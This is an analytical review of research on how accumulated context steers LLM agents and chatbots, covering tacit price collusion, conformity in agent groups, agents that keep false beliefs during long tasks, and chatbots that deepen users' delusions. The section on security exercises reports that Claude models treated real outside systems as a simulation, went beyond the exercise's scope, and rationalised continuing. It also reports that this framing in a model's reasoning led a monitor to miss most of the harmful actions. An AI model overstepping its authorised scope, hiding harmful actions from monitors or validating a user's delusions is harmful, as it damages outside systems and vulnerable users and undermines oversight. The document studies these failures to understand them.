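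Hiding one seller's view of its rival's prices also removed most of the increase, but both the payoff and the influence explanations predict that. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut or pick up a habit of pricing high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference. Agents that set a price every round using the raw history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high even when the cheaper seller won every customer. Agents that occasionally chose a range of prices based on summaries of their own profits moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison shows that presentation matters but not which part of it.

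The clearest evidence that context affects prices comes from an experiment by Fish and colleagues. They rewound a session to a chosen point and replaced the seller's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The seller then set substantially higher prices, although the payoffs, the model and the past prices were unchanged. So a shared payoff can give sellers a reason to keep prices high, and the text in the context affects how strongly they act on it.

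Messages between sellers have a less certain effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran an auction with five sellers and five buyers, in which the competitive price was $90. When sellers could exchange messages, their asking prices were higher and more alike. But the average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, with overlapping margins of error, and sellers' profits did not clearly rise. The average rose to $96.26 when the chief executive sent a message demanding high margins and threatening that sellers would otherwise be "decommissioned". Turning off messages is a good way to test whether communication matters, but it can't show whether a message changes what a seller considers normal or helps it strike a profitable deal.

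### Groups that settle on one opinion

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), random pairs of agents running the same model each chose one of two words and scored points if they matched. Groups often settled on a word more consistently than individual preferences would suggest, and sometimes on the word that individual agents preferred less. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more the preference reversed. Independent choices can't explain this reversal. But because matching earned points, an agent had a reason to follow its partners even if they had not changed its view, so influence is easier to isolate when there is no such reward.

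In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), panels of copies with different roles judged code, job applicants or scientific papers over five rounds, with no such reward. The variance of their scores typically fell by half or more, and the average score changed less from round to round. Ganesh and colleagues call this slowing "inertia", a growing resistance to change, but any group that settles on an answer will slow down. Their hiring experiment provides better evidence. They instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds, and the other evaluators became biased too and remained so after the instruction was removed. This shows that the others became biased through influence, but it doesn't establish that influence made the bias last, because the earlier assessments could still affect the discussion. Mixing different models did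 not prevent the bias.

A group can also converge without getting closer to the truth. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if agents update on each other's answers in a certain Bayesian way, their expected belief in the correct answer stays the same throughout a debate. Their belief is a martingale, like that of the coin-tossing predictor, with the other agents' answers in place of the coin tosses.

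De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closest to separating influence from the same choice made independently. They gave 50 copies of a model one of two opinions each, then repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which it wanted to support. The copies had no memory, no payoff and no arguments to read. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A). Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the choices mostly fitted

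log-odds of choosing A = 2β(m + h).

Here h is the model's own bias towards A, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. If independent choice were the whole explanation, m would make no difference.

This is the toy chatbot's rule applied to a group instead of a single conversation. The weight w is 2β, and the bias acts like a fixed piece of evidence, so a group can have two stable states only if β is above 1. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, an agent chooses A only 8% of the time, and the group settles with about 6% supporting A, even though every member prefers A. Raising h to 0.3 removes this second stable state, and the group always returns to A.

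For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can remain stuck on the opinion its members disfavour. De Marzo and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary of this range by starting groups on the disfavoured side. They also tested whether a temporary disturbance could have a lasting effect, by adding agents whose opinions were fixed and later removing them. This kind of test has yet to be done on conversations between two copies. On gender self-identification versus biological sex classification, 35 of these agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect.

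The group that kept its new opinion had an attractor in the strict sense, although none of its agents remembered anything. The opinion persisted only in the list that each agent read before answering. An agent asked without the list would return to the model's usual preference.

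## False beliefs that agents keep during long tasks

An agent working alone on a long task soon has more history than fits in its context, so it writes notes, summaries and plans, and later acts on those instead of the full history. Starting again from an empty context normally clears whatever frame a model had settled into, but an agent that carries its notes into the new context loses this safeguard.

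Suppose an agent calls an online service three times and gets no answer. It might reasonably put the chance that the service has shut down at 80%, but write only "API X failed" in its notes, an example from *Belief Memory* (2026). The note omits the remaining 20% and the fact that the conclusion rests on three timeouts. Suppose also that a workaround takes 20 minutes and another try takes one. If the note included the probability, the agent would have reason to try again, because a 20% chance of avoiding the workaround saves four minutes on average. With only "API X failed" to go on, the agent expects another try to waste a minute, so it never makes the observation that would correct the note. *Belief Memory* calls this "self-reinforcing error" and proposes storing rival conclusions with their probabilities.

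In the toy model of the chatbot, contrary evidence arrived at every turn, whatever the chatbot did. But an agent chooses many of its own observations, so an error in its notes can keep it from seeing contrary evidence, as well as outweigh any it does see.

A false memory can also override an answer that the model can work out. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent solving school maths problems had a memory that linked doubling with the word "Tuesday". It identified 61 as the correct answer to a new problem but still doubled it and answered 122.

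### An item that did not exist

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent kept a list of goals and replaced its recent history with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the summaries again. In what the report calls "context poisoning", false statements about the game sometimes got into the goals and summaries and could take a very long time to undo.

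In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called TEA instead. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed the TEA, which does not exist in that version, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

This error came from the model's training data, and it could last a long time even if the model weighed evidence without bias. An agent that is 99% sure the TEA is in one of 100 equally likely places should still be 98% sure after searching 50 of them without finding it. In a later run, Gemini was instructed to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several such errors, though it may also have lost useful knowledge.

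A second instance of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns to criticise the play and point out hallucinations. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this critic contributed to some fixations. A reviewer that reads the same false summaries as the player has little independent evidence against them.

### Shops that failed on paper

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a simulated vending machine business. The breakdowns usually began with a small mistake. An email gave a delivery date, the agent tried to restock on the morning of that date, and the goods arrived later in the day. Waiting a few hours and checking again would have solved the problem. Three runs went differently:

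| Agent and false belief | Evidence against it | What the agent did with the evidence | What ended the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: its business had closed | The $2 daily fee continued | Reported the fee to the FBI as theft | Nothing before the run ended |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing | The goods were in its inventory | Never checked again, and sent demands with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second | Nothing before its money ran out |
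| Gemini 2.0 Flash: its business had failed | An email about the delivery was in its inbox | Read the email without drawing the conclusion | It noticed that the email was later than its failed attempt to restock |

Haiku's belief lasted because Haiku stopped testing it. Sonnet received contrary evidence but interpreted it to fit its belief, treating a fee that should have shown the business was still open as proof of a crime against a closed one. Gemini recovered more than 800 messages after declaring failure, then restocked the machine and made some sales. It already had the decisive evidence, so its recovery depended on looking at that evidence again.

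A false belief can also start a breakdown that then continues for other reasons. In its worst run, o3-mini assumed that goods still in transit had arrived. Later it began typing its commands in the wrong format and spent about 1,300 messages unable to issue any, repeatedly announcing that it would move to the next day. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" for a shift from coherent but wrong behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It detects meltdowns from patterns in tool use but does not establish what causes them.

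Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the shop into a real office in 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a shopkeeper nicknamed Claudius. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, the company that restocked the shop. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and said it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although its instructions described it as a digital agent. When staff reminded it that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

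The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting at which the security team told Claudius that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. No such meeting had taken place. Claudius gave staff this explanation and stopped claiming to be a person.

A second false belief ended the first one after other people's corrections had failed to. The joke may have worked because it explained everything in the context, including both the claims to be human and the objections, whereas a correction alone left the earlier claims unexplained. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered.

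The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It reports a more successful shop and mentions no repeat of the identity episode. The newer models also had better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

Many of the remaining mistakes were errors but not fixed beliefs, since people could easily talk the agents into and out of them. A member of staff convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's chief executive agent, and Claudius then announced that an employee had won the actual job. When someone explained that a planned contract for onions would break a 1958 US law, the agents cancelled it.

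### A simulation that was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four Claude models that had reached real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, treated the real internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was covered by the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 also thought the systems were part of the exercise, but never called them simulated.

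The simulation frame therefore came from people, and it was a reasonable starting point. How the two models treated the evidence against it matters more.

Anthropic showed each tool result from a Mythos 5 session to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the session, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% as real, described 72% as part of a simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias, because the copies answered a direct question and had not read the prompt. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should discount some signs of reality.

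But a prompt that suggests a simulation should not outweigh signs of reality for long, and Mythos 5's session lasted almost 1,900 actions. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would then make the real internet more likely, since 2⁷ is 128.

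However, the signs are not independent if the simulation is very good. The research model tested its environment at length and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. No observation could count as evidence against this, because a perfect replica would produce exactly what the real internet produces. The model should have rejected the idea as improbable from the start, since hardly anyone would build such a replica for an exercise. Mythos 5 maintained its belief that it was in an exercise in a similar way, by explaining real companies' security scanners as scripted parts of it.

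Mythos 5 sometimes noticed the problem. At action 81 it remarked that a website's protections resembled the real internet's, but at action 82 it decided that the internet was probably simulated after all. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in about 15% by action 250.

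The figure fell to nearly zero after the software first replaced the old context with a summary, then rose back to about 40% after the second replacement. A summary can apparently strengthen or weaken a frame, perhaps depending on what it leaves out.

### The frame or the task?

Near the end of its session, the research model recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the session from this point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It backed off every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. Because these statements appeared as the model's own reasoning, the results are good evidence of self-conditioning.

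Whether the model would have stopped eventually is less clear. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance over 100 actions would be about 43%. If the model kept the same frame throughout, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The belief that the environment was simulated explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. At one decision point, Anthropic added evidence that the environment was real, which raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only a line stating outright that it had reached the public internet made it abandon its original plan, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated substitute.

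When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it reverted to certainty that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or reduced its actions. These answers look more like justifications for a plan than reasons for it. Anthropic therefore lists recklessness, the willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as a separate fault from biased reasoning.

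The pressure to finish the task also affected the research model. Its assigned target had shut down, leaving it nothing legitimate to do. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay that started from the shutdown.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". If those turns came from the original session, they would also have shown the model ignoring the reminder, which could encourage it to keep doing so. Testing the reminder with three turns of harmless work after it would help separate the influence of that example from the effect of the reminder being further back in the context.

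The framing in Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about half when it saw only the actions, their results and the user's messages.

Newer models seem less prone to this. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a false simulation frame. The original transcripts are a better test of that. When asked just before the harmful steps in the two sessions with the simulation frame, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of answers, far more often than Mythos 5. But it was judging another model's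 words, which may be easier to doubt than its own.

### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Ordinary errors can explain how most of these beliefs began. Gemini mixed up two versions of a game, and several models misread the same kind of delivery email. Such errors might also explain why the beliefs lasted, if the agents could not remember or interpret what they saw.

*Vending-Bench* found almost no correlation (0.17) across nine models between the day sales stopped and the day the context filled up. Nine model averages are too few to rule out a link, but GPT-4o mini also did worse with more context, which a simple shortage of memory wouldn't explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never retrieved them, so any false belief it kept must have persisted through its running context rather than its notes.

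A more direct test is to remove the false record and see whether the agent recovers. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old logs of GPT-3.5 attempting simulated household tasks. After each failure, the agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before the next attempt. In 16 tasks the reflections became repetitive, and none of the 121 reflections from those tasks named the correct object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although every attempt began with the correct instructions.

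Without its reflections, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, which had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object in its reflections but solved only the same two tasks. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from a lack of ability, with the false reflections as another symptom. The comparison is less reliable because Dixit and colleagues report that the agent with its original reflections took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks, but also that it solved none of them within ten.

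More specific feedback helped a little. When a program listed the failed actions, 86% of reflections named the right object and the agent solved three tasks. But the new prompt also restated the task, which alone could explain the better reflections.

The clearest case of a harmful note comes from a much newer model. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every hour the software cleared the context and restored the island, but the agents kept their memory files and rarely deleted anything from them. In later tests, removing the description of a useful technique made agents worse at the task that needed it. Removing a false belief improved performance, which suggests that the note was causing the errors, rather than faulty perception.

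One of these agents also corrected a false note without help. It had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, then tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Its instructions encouraged curiosity and set no goal, and the island reset every hour, so it had almost nothing to lose by trying again. Mythos 5, by contrast, had a task to finish and might have had to give it up to test its frame properly.

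## Escalating role-play and delusional conversations with users

Emptying the context does not clear the frame when a model is talking with a person, because the person remembers it and can bring it into the next conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but the spiral continued. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 such cases.

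### How a conversation escalates

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had spent the preceding weeks discussing his plan with Sarai, a chatbot companion on the app Replika. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes their exchanges. When Chail said he was an assassin (a Sith, a *Star Wars* villain), Sarai said it was "impressed". When he shared his plan, Sarai called it "very wise". He asked, "Do you still love me knowing that I'm an assassin?", and Sarai answered, "Absolutely I do".

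That last question presupposes that Chail is an assassin, and so does any answer that is only about love. Escalation mostly works this way. The user proposes an idea, and the chatbot accepts it and adds a detail. The user takes the detail as confirmation from someone else, and the next message starts from the enlarged idea. Continuing takes only one more small step, while objecting means going back on everything the two have already agreed on.

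Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this "bidirectional belief amplification". *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

The chatbot can contribute to a delusion through validation, which is accepting what the user already believes, or elaboration, which is adding delusional content that the user did not supply. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. It suggests that validation may be more dangerous for people already prone to delusions, while elaboration could draw in people who would never have thought of the idea themselves.

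A user who writes "I am an assassin" could be starting a game or stating a sincere belief, and the words are the same in both cases. In a game, the model is right to play along. But if the model continues a story, the user may read the reply as a statement of fact, without either of them signaling the change or knowingly stating a falsehood.

Grok 4.1 Fast escalated delusional conversations from the first message. When a test user described an evil being in the mirror, Grok confirmed the haunting and told the user to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards. Its written reasoning sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked whether they were. In another test, a user declared love for the chatbot, and Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added a name for the chatbot and some shared discoveries to the message,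 Grok said it loved the user too. Those few details were enough to start the role-play, so escalation doesn't always need a long context.

A model can also try to protect the user without leaving the story. Gemini 3 Pro urged a user to keep taking his mood stabilisers on the grounds that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation he thought he lived in. The advice was sound, but the reason given for it supported his delusion. Nicholls and colleagues call this approach "harm reduction within the frame", and the protection fails as soon as the user decides that the chatbot has misunderstood the simulation's rules.

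### What real conversations show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model label the messages with 28 codes. On a sample, its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

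Users and chatbots also tended to follow each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times their usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point.

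A feedback loop would produce these figures, but so would the ordinary similarity between neighbouring messages in a conversation, just as neighbouring questions were alike in Simhi and colleagues' refusal experiment. A user who sets up a romantic role-play will get romantic replies throughout, and someone absorbed in it will probably keep talking whatever the chatbot says. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show which of these patterns are specific to delusions.

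In one log, a frame survived the end of a conversation. The user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The pasted text worked like an agent's notes, and the user took its effect on the chatbot as further evidence.

### What a longer history does to the model

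*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on the same material by replaying excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs and asking each model for the next reply. The new replies were never added to the transcript, so every model received the same history. Delusional content appeared in 86.2% of the original replies in these excerpts, 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's.

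The improvement over the original replies is exaggerated. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but its rate was 50.3% when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts. They had chosen the excerpts because the replies were harmful, so a new reply from the same model would usually be less harmful. According to the summary of *DelusionEval*, the original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories that the replay lacked. The 50.3% is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the 86.2%.

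Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. With 350 earlier messages added to the context, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Every additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and claims of a personal relationship by about 6. These increases remained after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, so imitation of its earlier replies can't fully explain them.

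Nicholls and colleagues found that the effect of conversation history depends on the model. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. The team then tested five other models with no history, the first 50 turns or the full conversation, presenting the earlier turns as the model's own. Each model answered 12 test messages in each condition, and human raters scored the answers for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

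GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its scores did not change significantly. The other two models became more careful. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

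In the better answers, Claude said that it was not Anima, admitted that it had helped build the delusion, though another model had written the earlier replies, and urged Lee to contact other people. So a model can stop agreeing even after a long history of agreement in its own voice. But Claude did not always break from the delusion. In one answer to the full history, it warned Lee against recruiting followers but assured him that "The ledger is real."

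With more history, GPT-5.2 became safer, while *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 produced more delusional content. The difference may come from where the conversations started. A single message about living in a simulation could be philosophy, but Lee's first 50 turns make it clear that he is unwell. The excerpts in *DelusionEval* often already contained signs that the user was unwell, so the extra messages may have added more familiarity than information. A transcript contains both evidence about the user and examples of how the assistant behaves, and these can push a model in opposite directions.

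An experiment could separate the effects of Lee's messages and the chatbot's replies by keeping all of his messages and replacing the replies with careful ones. If GPT-4o then answered safely, the earlier replies presented as its own would be the main problem. If it still went along with the delusion, Lee's messages would be enough. Nicholls and colleagues used one invented history and usually one answer per test message, so their result also needs repeating with other users and delusions.

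### Thirty days of the same messages

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a fictional user, in order, one for each day. The user starts with work stress and a question about data tracking. By day 6 he feels isolated and wonders whether the information he receives online is really random. By day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts, and by day 13 his suspicion has spread to his friends, colleagues and family.

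Four psychology students rated how far each reply treated these experiences as possible signs of a mental health problem, which the paper calls clinical framing. Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories, but two models fit none of them:

| Trajectory | Models | First day of clinical framing | Days on which the model advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
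| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Late or unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Joining in the delusion | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |
| Early and steady (not among the four) | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 5 and 6 | 23 and 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same framing for all 30 days, while its successor changed its framing on day 6. The messages were identical, so the difference must come from the models. As the user deteriorated, the four models that never recognised the problem explained less and offered more emotional support, which deepened their involvement.

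The GPT-5.1 models failed differently. They eventually recognised the problem consistently, but kept presenting themselves as the user's helper and never suggested a break from the conversation. This matters in this script because the chatbot itself becomes part of the user's delusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite fault. On day 3 it was already treating the conversation as a clinical matter and advising the user to disengage, though he had said only that he slept badly, kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and wondered how closely companies could track people. Later messages justified its concern, but a model that treats a conversation as clinical so early could misread a user with an ordinary worry about privacy.

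Claude Opus 4.1 switched almost all at once, on day 21. Slowly accumulating evidence can produce such a jump, as it did when Bigelow and colleagues gave models more and more examples of a persona. But the messages also became more alarming, and the one on day 21 might have caused the switch by itself. Sending each day's message in a new conversation would show how much the history contributed. The scripted user also never reacts to the model's replies, so the experiment tests only how the conversation affects the model, not how it affects the user.

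### Simulating both sides

Dohnány and colleagues simulated both the user and the chatbot in over 300 ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, who discussed a worrying event at work with another copy playing the chatbot. They gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia in either side's messages increased paranoia in the other's.

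Both speakers were copies of one model, so this is self-play with a paranoid character. It shows that GPT-4o-mini adapts to paranoid text, as Dohnány and colleagues say, but a simulated user can't show how a person's beliefs would change. Changing how the chatbot responds seems to help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of such language in the user's messages.

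### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues replaced the person with an equation to find out whether faulty reasoning is necessary for a spiral. Their simulated user begins with even odds on a question that has two possible answers, for example whether vaccines are safe (the truth) or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
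2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it acts sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

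A report of danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by 1.5. A report of safety divides them by 1.5, so the reports change the odds only by how many more there are of one kind than the other. A lead of 11 reports of danger gives odds of 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, a probability of 98.9%. A lead of 12 gives odds of about 130 to 1, a probability of 99.2%.

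Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, since the chance that honest evidence would ever give the falsehood a lead of 12 is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of the users spiralled. Its reports carry no information about vaccines, so users become certain of the truth or the falsehood with equal probability. Early rounds matter most. If the first report supports the falsehood, the user has about a 74% chance of ending up certain of it, and the chance rises to 97% once the falsehood has a lead of three.

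This is worse than what happened to the coin-tossing predictor that learned from its own samples. That predictor also became certain without any information, but its average belief stayed the same. Here, a user who is 60% sure of the falsehood should expect an impartial chatbot to support it 52% of the time, but a fully sycophantic one supports it 60% of the time. The user's belief therefore tends to move further in the direction it already leans.

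The paper's settings also imply a tipping point for chatbots that are only partly sycophantic. Let q be the user's confidence in the falsehood. The next report supports the falsehood with probability πq + 0.4(1 − π), which exceeds one half when

q > 0.4 + 0.1/π.

Above this tipping point, the user gets more support for the falsehood than for the truth, and the belief tends to grow. If the model's sycophancy, π, is below about 17%, the tipping point would be above 100%, so even a convinced user tends to return to the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy of current models. At 50%, the tipping point is a confidence of 60%, which a single misleading report can produce.

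### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

The first remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested was a chatbot that never invents evidence but still chooses what to report. It reduced spirals without eliminating them. Any one piece of evidence has only a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, but the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore find a true report to support a user's false opinion in most rounds:

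| Sycophancy (π) | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent evidence | Tipping point if it must be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

Users who start undecided tend to move towards the truth when the chatbot is truthful, but a run of misleading reports can still push some of them past the tipping point.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The forewarned user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how sycophantic this one was, and learned about both the chatbot and the vaccines from the conversation. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the level, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user stopped relying on the reports. The truthful chatbot was more dangerous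 to a forewarned user than the one that invented reports, because selective truths were harder to detect.

The paper's title says that spirals happen "even in ideal Bayesians", but the user who spirals half the time isn't ideal in every respect, because they assume the chatbot is impartial and can never revise that assumption, even after a hundred rounds of agreement. A forewarned user can revise their view of the chatbot, and probability theory limits how often they go wrong. Starting from even odds, a user with a correct model of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy that user considered possible. So most of the large effect comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots, which is true but a weaker claim than the title suggests.

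The simulation also leaves out most of what happened to Torres. It does not model the user's mood, friendships or sleep. The simulated user considers only one fixed question, so the belief can become more certain but not more elaborate. The user gets no evidence from outside the conversation and treats each report as new evidence, whereas a real chatbot may repeat the same argument in different words.

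The weight of a report also stays fixed. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) treat a chatbot's output as testimony and suggest that a persona, a memory of past conversations and a warm tone may lead a user to give it more weight. If every report multiplied the odds by 3 instead of 1.5, a lead of five reports would be enough to reach 99%.

The simulated chatbot also has no context. It responds only to the user's latest opinion and is as sycophantic in round 100 as in round 1, so only the user's belief carries over between rounds. A spiral therefore doesn't require self-conditioning in the model. In the experiments by Nicholls and colleagues, only the transcript carried over. Both carry over in a real conversation, so an intervention that clears only one may leave enough of the delusion in the other to restore it.

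### Do chatbots cause the delusions?

Psychiatrists disagree about what to call these cases, partly because the popular term "AI psychosis" suggests both a cause and a diagnosis. Nicholls and colleagues prefer "AI-associated delusions" because most of the reported cases lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of typical psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" but states that nobody has yet established a causal link.

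A 2026 paper by psychiatrists at King's College London and the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Germany, covered by Futurism, proposes an "amplification spiral". According to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*, the paper says a chatbot may act as an amplifier, worsening symptoms in someone already vulnerable to psychosis, or as a catalyst, helping to bring on delusional beliefs in someone with no earlier diagnosis through ordinary processes such as confirmation bias and social influence. The paper presents the spiral as a model of a process, not as a measure of anyone's risk.

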